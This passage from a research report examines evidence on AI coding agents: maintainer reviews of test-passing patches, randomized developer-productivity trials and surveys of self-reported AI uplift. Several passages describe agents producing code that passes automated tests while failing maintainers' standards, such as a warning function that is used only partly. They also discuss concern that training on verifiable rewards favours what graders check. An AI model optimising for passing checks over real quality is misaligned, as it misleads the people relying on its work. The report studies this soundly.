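METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a patch that the tests had wrongly failed on only one issue. OpenAI's engineers found serious flaws in the tests for about 16% of the whole benchmark, so METR may have missed some good patches in its small check. If it did, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

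Maintainers rejected some of the code over style or project conventions. They rejected other code after finding that it did not solve the problem or broke something else, and better tests could have caught those failures. Counting only mergeable code as a success also shortens the time horizon, from about 50 minutes to about 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks, but the drop is far larger than the differences at issue in most disputes about how to fit the curve.

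Maintainers miss problems too, so a merge rate can overstate the quality of agents' code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to make code run faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original pull request also made about 70% of those fixes.

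### Do checkable rewards widen the gap?

If the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing, benchmarks will exaggerate progress as well as ability. In METR's data, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls its results weak evidence of a slower trend in merge rates, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

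The gap could plausibly widen, though, because companies train coding models partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each attempt. Clear documentation doesn't raise the score unless somebody has found a way to check it. METR suggested in 2025 that this kind of training might make models better at work that a program can grade than at other work.

In a training experiment in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the model improved most at what its reward covered. A reward for correctness alone raised first-attempt success from 35.2% to 39.6%, but raised the precision of the model's verification only from 26.8% to 28.5%. Starting from the same model, a broader reward that also covered verification raised the two figures to 43.0% and 41.7%, so the broader reward did not reduce correctness. But a program can score verification, so the experiment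 provides little evidence about readability.

Comparisons between generations of models give the theory less support. According to METR's maintainers, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as those two models but had substantially more trouble with quality, so models with similar test scores can differ considerably in code quality. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on problems that both had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved more problems than their predecessors, but automated quality checks showed no consistent improvement or decline in the code. One check gave identical results for 66 of the 71 problems that both Claude models had solved, leaving too few differences to detect a modest change in either direction.

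Some of the trouble may also come from bad tests, which companies can replace. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests made the reward more reliable without lowering performance on a standard benchmark. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed 32.4% of the graders' verdicts on SWE-bench Pro, which inherits its tests from the original projects, and 1.4% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the checks by hand.

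Checkable rewards therefore plausibly explain why the gap exists, but there is little evidence that they are widening it. One could test this directly by training two copies of a model, one on tests alone and the other also on maintainers' judgements, and then having maintainers review both models' code blind. METR noted that if language models can judge the subjective qualities well enough to supply the reward, the gap need not be a lasting barrier.

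### Better instructions, more attempts and newer models

Each model in METR's March study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks it likely that better prompting and agent setups could fix many of the remaining problems.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the half of that reply about prompting on newer models. They built 303 repair tasks around requirements that reviewers had raised on real pull requests, with one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. In one of these pull requests, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic had added a feature by changing a public interface, and a reviewer objected that this would break other people's code.

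GPT-5.5 fixed about 75% of the bugs whether or not its instructions mentioned the requirement. Among its working fixes, 54.6% met the requirement when the instructions left it out and 70.5% when they included it. Including the requirement thus prevented about a third of the violations, but almost 30% of the working fixes still violated it. The other three models fixed 3 to 10 percentage points fewer bugs when the instructions included the requirement, although some of that difference could be chance because they attempted each task only once.

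SWE-Gate does not test revision after feedback, which might help more because a reviewer who has seen the code can point to the exact problem. Giving feedback also takes the reviewer's time. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a database project, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, and says that creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one. De Icaza (2026), who maintains a terminal emulator library, is more positive in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, reporting that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. The two reports are compatible, since they come from different projects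 and a roughly right fix still needs review.

No one seems to have repeated METR's blind review with 2026 models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the faults that would stop them from merging a solution. Tests check for some of these faults, and a language model judges others. A solution with any such fault scores zero, while other solutions earn points for quality.

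One task asks for a new function that a program should use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, so an ordinary test would pass the code. If somebody later changes where the function sends its output, the remaining lines will still go to the old place.

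In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% on new, harder tasks. Because no solution can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have had no fault that would block a merge. Newer models can therefore produce a good deal of code that meets maintainers' written criteria. These scores can't be used to tell whether the gap METR measured has shrunk, because the tasks are different and Cognition does not publish a tests-only score for them. Maintainers also do not review the individual solutions.

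These standards may matter less once AI does most of the maintenance. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, because tidy code is useful to anyone working on a growing project. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tests this with pairs of solutions to the same task, one by a person and one by an agent, that both pass the task's tests. An agent then has to make a further change to each. Across four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents did worse overall when they built on the agent-written code.

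## Randomized trials with software developers

Reviewers can judge how much repair AI-written code needs, but not whether developers finish sooner with AI, even after making those repairs. To measure this, researchers have timed developers at work and randomly assigned when they could use AI. Random assignment matters because if developers chose for themselves and mostly used AI for easy tasks, those tasks would go quickly even if the AI contributed nothing.

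### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour to carry on with that work. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project was about ten years old, with more than a million lines of code. Some of the projects are well known to AI researchers, including the machine-learning libraries scikit-learn and Transformers. The trial worked as follows:

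1. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up large jobs so that each task would take about two hours or less.
2. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually recording their screen, and reported the time each one took, including changes that a reviewer asked for.

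When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer on average, but part of that was bad luck in the coin flips. By the developers' own forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

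log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

In this equation, e^b is the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without AI, for tasks the developer expected to be equally long. This ratio was 1.19, which is the 19% slowdown. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% longer to 39% longer.

Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made the developers' tasks take 19% longer. The developers' forecasts had implied that AI would cut their time by 24%, and the 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts who were given a description of the trial predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Even after finishing their tasks, the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

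The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had expected the largest savings. But they misjudged its overall effect, which is hard to notice from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. In Complex Systems' podcast interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker said that one trial of this size may not show that people are systematically too optimistic. But he thought it did show that their reports are unreliable, including AI researchers' estimates of their own speedup.

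The bottom of the interval is close to zero, so the evidence against a 20% saving is much stronger than the evidence for a slowdown of any particular size. The interval also treats the tasks as independent of each other. If AI helps some people much more than others, the uncertainty about developers in general is wider than the interval shows. Three quarters of the 16 developers were slower with AI.

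### Possible causes of the slowdown

METR examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. Most of the checks compare small groups of tasks, so they are suggestive at best.

One of the five factors is the developers' over-optimism about the AI. They were free not to use it, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown if they had judged it accurately.

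Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that the developers already knew the work well. Before the random assignment, they rated their experience with each type of task and how much documentation they would need to look up. The slowdown was larger on familiar tasks and on those that needed little looking up. One developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that an agent had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code.

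The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI-written code. More than half said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand. In the screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time than when working without AI.

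The last two causes are the size of the projects and the amount of unwritten knowledge they depend on. A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line supports some old data format, which the model can't tell from the line itself. One participant, whose project had about a million lines, wrote afterwards that the agent repeatedly failed to follow the conventions of existing tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. The participant had to check its work continually, but also found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game.

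Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why 69% kept using Cursor after the study even though it had slowed them down. If people judge their speed partly by how tired they feel, they may think they worked faster when the work was only easier. METR found mixed evidence that trading speed for ease contributed to the slowdown, since other developers noticed no difference in effort.

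### Objections to the trial

The trial had only 16 developers, but each worked both with and without AI, so it does not depend on comparing fast developers with slow ones. The slowdown also appeared under many different analyses. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions took 24% longer with AI, and those who completed all their assigned tasks took 21% longer. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when METR used the length of the recordings and 24% when it used the reported times. These checks make a measurement error less likely, but the 16 expert maintainers are still not representative of programmers in general.

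Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and the slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI. That could mean the tool takes a long time to master or that this developer had become worse at working without AI, but a single case could also be due to chance.

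Developers may also have used AI to do more on each task instead of finishing sooner. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though this difference was not statistically significant. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and the developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. If extra work were the main cause of the slowdown, we would expect them to have been slowed down more.

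Some readers worried that hourly pay rewards slow work. That incentive existed in both conditions, so it would explain the result only if it led developers to slow down more when they had AI. METR had considered paying per task, but this could have encouraged developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

The most common objection is that large, mature projects are an unusually hard setting for AI. METR agrees, and expects that AI may help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. The choice of setting limits what the trial can show, but doesn't make the result wrong. The trial is also no longer evidence about the best available tools, because the developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.

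A participant also later admitted to holding back some tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, a problem that seemed minor at the time.

### Earlier trials that found gains

The slowdown was surprising partly because most earlier trials had found that AI helped.

| Trial (year published) | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot (2023) | A basic web server in JavaScript | Time taken | 56% less |
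| Google (2024) | One complex task chosen by the researchers | Time taken | 21% less |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company (2025) | Developers' ordinary jobs | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| METR (2025) | Developers' own tasks in familiar projects | Time taken | 19% more |

Most of the earlier trials used weaker models than METR's trial did, so better AI cannot explain their larger gains. The difference must come from the developers, their tasks or how the gains were measured.

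In the first trial, developers wrote a basic web server using Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. Becker and colleagues point out that programs like this are probably common in models' training data. The developers also had no existing project to understand, and they could see the tests their code had to pass. The Google trial gave 96 of the company's engineers a more realistic task, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). But the task was still assigned, so the engineers could not draw on years of experience with the particular code as METR's developers could.

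The company trials are more convincing because they followed 4,867 developers doing their real jobs. However, they counted completed work, mainly pull requests, and developers can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a larger rise in weekly pull requests at Microsoft (12.9–21.8%) than at Accenture (7.5–8.7%).

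Developers' seniority and familiarity with the code may matter even more. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes the company trials as finding that junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their code saw little or no measurable speedup. METR's participants were all senior developers working on code they knew. Little or no speedup is much closer to METR's slowdown, whose interval starts at 2%, than the two headline figures are to each other.

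Later reviews confirm that the results depend heavily on the setting and the measure, so an average over all these studies would not mean much. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) describes field experiments that found anything from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counts 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses five.

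### The follow-up of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were already spreading among developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, and some of these projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

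| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Taken at face value, the follow-up suggests that AI had started to save time, but both results are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) believed that AI was helping more by early 2026, but based this mostly on conversations with developers and considered the trial's data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

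The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do about half of their tasks without it. One returning developer was torn between wanting to help with the research and liking AI too much. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably made developers less willing to accept working without AI.

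Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted their tasks but were then less likely to finish the ones that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those.

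Agents also made it difficult to measure how long a task takes. A developer might set two agents to work on separate tasks, switch between them, and finish both after two hours. If the developer records two hours for each task, the total is four hours when only two have passed, and the work appears to take twice as long with AI as it did. Recording only the time spent paying attention to each task would avoid this, but few people can track that reliably while switching between tasks.

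### How withheld tasks change the result

Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on tasks that nobody submits. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each. All ten would take 20 hours by hand and 12 + 2 = 14 hours with AI, a saving of 30%.

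Now suppose the developer wants to avoid doing the four tedious tasks by hand, and submits only one of them to the trial, along with the six on which AI makes no difference. These seven tasks take 14 hours by hand and 12.5 hours with AI, so a perfectly run trial would find a saving of about 11%. If the developer withheld all four tedious tasks, the trial would find no saving.

More participants wouldn't remove this bias. If a thousand developers chose tasks in the same way, their estimate of 11% would be very precise and correct for the tasks they submitted, but much too low for their work as a whole. Refusing to take part has the same effect, but it removes whole developers instead of single tasks.

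METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. That seems right, although some flaws in the data could make the speedup look larger than it was. For example, some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. If they wrote fewer tests when they used AI, they saved some of that time by doing less thorough work.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's public data, helps indicate how large the bias could be by examining whether AI helped more with some tasks than others. Over the whole sample, AI saved 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%.

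These differences support METR's explanation, because they suggest that AI helps more on the tasks where developers expect it to, which are the tasks they withheld. But TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference, and did not calculate how uncertain the figures are.

TFD also includes a rough correction, which assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks resemble those with high expected savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one who benefited most. This raises the overall saving to about 20%. Although the assumptions are meant to lean towards a large effect, the estimate can still be too low, because it relies on tasks that people were willing to do by hand. A task that takes two hours with AI instead of 20 by hand saves 90% of the time, and no adjustment can recover that saving from data that lack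 such tasks.

### New designs and newer trials

METR has considered several ways around the problem, including paying more and running shorter, more intensive trials, so that developers give up AI only briefly. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part. Such a trial would also need many more developers, because it compares different people instead of the same person's tasks.

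Another option is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can choose what to submit. However, METR's first trial was valuable largely because the developers did their own work, which they wouldn't be doing with a fixed task. METR is also interested in non-randomized methods, such as surveys, company records and automated analysis of coding-agent transcripts. These avoid the refusals but bring back the original problem of comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. For example, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have without them, but had to infer the baseline from other data.

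METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast. These times include only active human work, not hours when an agent worked alone.

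The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it does not directly show how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 did not slow anyone down on this task, Fable 5 made people at least 1.8 times as fast as they would have been without AI. METR could link several such comparisons to track progress from one model to the next without asking anyone to give up AI. But this comparison covered only one task, and the method can turn a small difference in results into a large difference in time, because people who optimize a script tend to find the big improvements early. If the Opus 4.6 group gained little in its last three hours, a slightly better approach would reach the same result much sooner.

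*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did include work without AI. Five people tried to reproduce a chosen result from each of 20 published papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. The assignment of people to papers was random, as was whether they had an agent running GPT-5.4. Each person made ten attempts of up to three hours each, five with the agent and five without.

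Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The true factor is probably larger, since five of the 25 attempts without AI hit the time limit and none of those with AI did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did everything by itself once the person had started it. A person who did something else meanwhile would have saved more time than the session lengths suggest.

Benchmark scores gave reason to expect a gain, because CORE-Bench tests this same task, reproducing papers, and the best agents had nearly perfect scores on it. METR's analysis also predicts a gain for this kind of work, where the code is unfamiliar and the goal is clearly defined. But the trial has serious weaknesses. All five participants were authors of the paper, they knew which condition they were in, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct, so an agent that quickly produced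 a wrong number would have counted as a success.

No one seems to have published a trial that compares developers' own everyday work with and without AI models from late 2026. Such a trial may no longer be practical, because the heaviest AI users, whose speedup matters most, are the least likely to accept being assigned to work without AI.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

Some engineers at AI companies do work similar to that in METR's first trial. They maintain large systems for training and running models, know these systems well, and have to change them carefully. But these companies now use much better models than the developers in that trial had.

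Researchers often do work that is less like the trial, such as writing short programs for a single experiment, starting new projects, or trying to get someone else's code to run. In this work, they have less existing code to accommodate and less reason to polish what they write. METR's analysis and the trial by Nadgir and colleagues both suggest that AI should help more in these cases. None of the trials tests whether AI helps people decide which experiments are worth running.

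METR's estimate for returning developers is an 18% saving in coding time, which makes coding about 1.22 times as fast (1/0.82). If coding is half of a researcher's work and nothing else gets faster, the formula Kwa used gives a rise of about 10% in research output per person. Under Greenblatt's rule for a fixed amount of compute, research as a whole then moves about 6% faster. Even a saving of 38%, the favourable end of METR's interval, would speed it up by only about 14%. Taken at face value, the follow-up implies an acceleration too small for most outsiders to notice. The true acceleration could be larger, because the tasks missing from the study may be the ones that AI had changed most.

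The trials also time only the person who writes the code. METR counted the work authors did after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but not the time reviewers spent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 companies as they adopted AI tools. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Developers in such a company could accurately report finishing their own work sooner even though the company gained much less.

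## Surveys of researchers and engineers

People who would refuse to join a trial may still answer a survey, because it doesn't require them to give up AI. Surveys are also easy to repeat with each new model. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times since 2025, and the gains staff report have grown quickly. But the answers all rely on people's guesses about how much they would have done without AI.

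### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with.

Two smaller surveys appear in system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its tests of each new model. In November 2025, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mainly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, to assess Claude Opus 4.5. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then estimated how much more productive it made them. None thought it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

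The 18 participants' median estimate was a 100% gain in productivity, or twice the output, and the mean was 220%. Nine put the gain below 100%, so the other nine must have averaged more than 340%, or 4.4 times the output. Most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, which suggests that much of the gain came from the software around the model.

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, choosing them from a wider range of roles because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked whether three months of improvements to the surrounding tools would probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic followed up with the five who answered "likely" or "already", some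 of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of their own gains. It reported that all five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

Estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, and the median was again 100%. The second group contained fewer heavy users, so the equal medians are not evidence that the two models were equally helpful.

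METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the design of the second survey. The lowest probability people could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 1% chance of a drop-in replacement had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see. Only the five people who gave worrying answers received follow-up questions, and one of them never directly said that the model fell short. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, letting people enter any percentage, and reporting how long participants had used the model. The flaws METR found would tend to make the model look less capable, whereas the usual concern about self-reported productivity is that it is too high.

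In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. That condition excludes tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick. The answer is close to an uplift on old tasks if respondents took the condition literally, but they may not have done so in a quick poll. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

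By October, staff were reporting that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this number comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. A few high answers can pull an average far above what most people said. For example, if nine people answer 3 and one answers 93, the average is 12.

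| Date | Respondents | AI in question | Reported productivity or speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude in general | 1.5 times |
| November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026 | 16 in more varied roles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Claude Mythos Preview | Median 4 times |
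| October 2026 | Staff who voted on Slack | Most capable internal model | Average 12 times |

The sample, the question and the model all changed between surveys, so the table does not show a clean trend. Better models probably account for some of the rise, but it is hard to say how much.

The twelvefold figure measures labour, while METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before measures the rate of improvement, so the two cannot be compared directly. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make models improve about three times as fast as they would without AI. METR said that a rate three times the earlier one would not have surprised it. The earlier rate also included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI would give a higher figure than METR's. The polls may well be too high, but METR's estimate does not show that they are wildly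 wrong.

### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about the value of their work:

- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people who had your skills and knowledge but no AI, how many would it need?
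- A third question asked for a fraction of the value, and METR intended the answer to be roughly the reciprocal of the first one.

A person whose work is twice as valuable with AI should therefore answer two months to the first question and one half to the third. The answer to the second could be a little above two, because two people have to coordinate.

The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR was surprised that the first and third value questions gave noticeably different results, since they were supposed to measure the same thing. It was also surprised that the question about replacements did not clearly produce higher answers than the one about months. Wording alone can apparently change the reported gain from 40% to 100%.

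METR had expected the gains in speed to exceed the gains in value by more than they did. For example, if an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI does not help with anything else, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI. That is a speed uplift of 3.9, even if the website has little value. The gap may have been smaller than expected because few people have changed what they work on this much, or because people answer every question from the same general impression of how much AI helps.

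For one of the value measures, METR asked about three dates. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Respondents expected a smaller proportional increase over the coming year than they remembered over the past year.

The figure for March 2025 is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time. Their forecasts implied that AI made them 1.32 times as fast, but when METR timed them, they were slower with AI. The survey's respondents did different work, and many of them may have gained from AI. But the developers in the trial gave a similar figure and were wrong, so we cannot tell from the survey whether the gain was real.

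### Checks on the answers

METR looked for careless responses by giving points for suspicious answers. For example, a response received three points if its value and speed answers clearly disagreed about whether AI helped at all. It received one point if the answers about months and replacements differed by a factor of three or more, and another if they differed by a factor of ten. METR removed the 10 responses with the most points, out of 359. Only about a third of responses received no points, and the most common problem was percentages of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Changing the cutoff made little difference to most results, though the median for speed was sensitive to it.

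Among the remaining responses, the different value measures were moderately correlated. This is some evidence that people were not answering at random, but someone with a mistaken belief about AI can also give consistent answers.

METR also compared the answers with what people said they would pay for AI tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep using them at work, which seems roughly compatible with large gains. But METR considers the evidence weak, because it used Claude to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their whole estimated pay. Most of the value of employees' extra work also goes to their employer. METR suggests asking employers instead, and taking away some respondents' AI access for a month so that the question has real consequences.

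The survey's most serious weakness may be its sample. METR found participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its own professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Heavier users reported larger gains, so if they were also more likely to respond, the medians are too high for technical workers in general. This bias matters less for estimating gains at AI companies, where heavy use is normal.

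METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group that METR examined. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff answer more accurately because they know about its earlier findings on overconfidence. They could also be overcorrecting, or doing work that AI helps with less. The response rate may also contribute, since it was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer an unexpected email, a group in which most people answer will report lower gains even if it benefits just as much.

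METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of its staff's work rather than from their opinions. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. They cover only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude Code, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Low survey answers about AI's value are therefore compatible with large time savings on particular tasks.

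Finally, METR examined the seven responses in which at least two value measures were 10 times or more.

- In two cases METR could see public work produced with AI, and it was confident that both people had overstated the gain.
- In two others, the descriptions did not match METR's sense of what agents can do.
- One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of work more than its value.
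- For the remaining two, there was too little information to judge.

METR reviewed the seven informally and could not confirm a tenfold gain in any of them, though valuable work inside a company might not be publicly visible. Seven responses out of 349 barely affect a median but could noticeably raise an average, so the review is another reason to be wary of the October polls.

### How much to correct for overestimation

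The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, when it had added 19%. There is more than one way to adjust later surveys for a possible similar error, so the adjusted figures would depend on the method chosen.

One way to correct a self-reported speedup is to subtract 39 percentage points from the share of time that people say they save. Someone who reports being three times as fast is saying that AI saves 67% of the time. Subtracting 39 points leaves a saving of 28%, which makes the person 1.4 times as fast. The other way is to divide the reported speedup by 1.49, because tasks took 1.49 times (1.19/0.80) as long as developers believed. By this method, the same person is 2 times as fast.

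| Reported speedup | After subtracting 39 points | After dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 12 times | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Subtraction cannot be right for large speedups, because it would give a speedup of only 2.6 even if AI did all of somebody's work instantly. Division avoids that problem, but there is no good evidence that the error stays at 1.49 as tools improve. To METR's knowledge, the 2025 trial is the only study that has compared beliefs with measurements for the same people and the same quantity.

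The error in people's estimates of the time AI saves them may well have shrunk, because it is harder to be wrong about whether a job took an hour or a day than to mistake a 20% slowdown for a 20% saving. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant warned that it would be a mistake to still be citing the result three months later. Someone replied that people should be wary of looking for reasons to dismiss a study that shows their own impressions to be wrong. Both points are reasonable. The warning is a good reason not to reuse the study's number, but people still get little feedback on their guesses. Agents may also have made guessing harder, because people now have to imagine doing by hand work that they only supervised.

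Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do. But METR points out that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so some of the difference is probably due to better AI.

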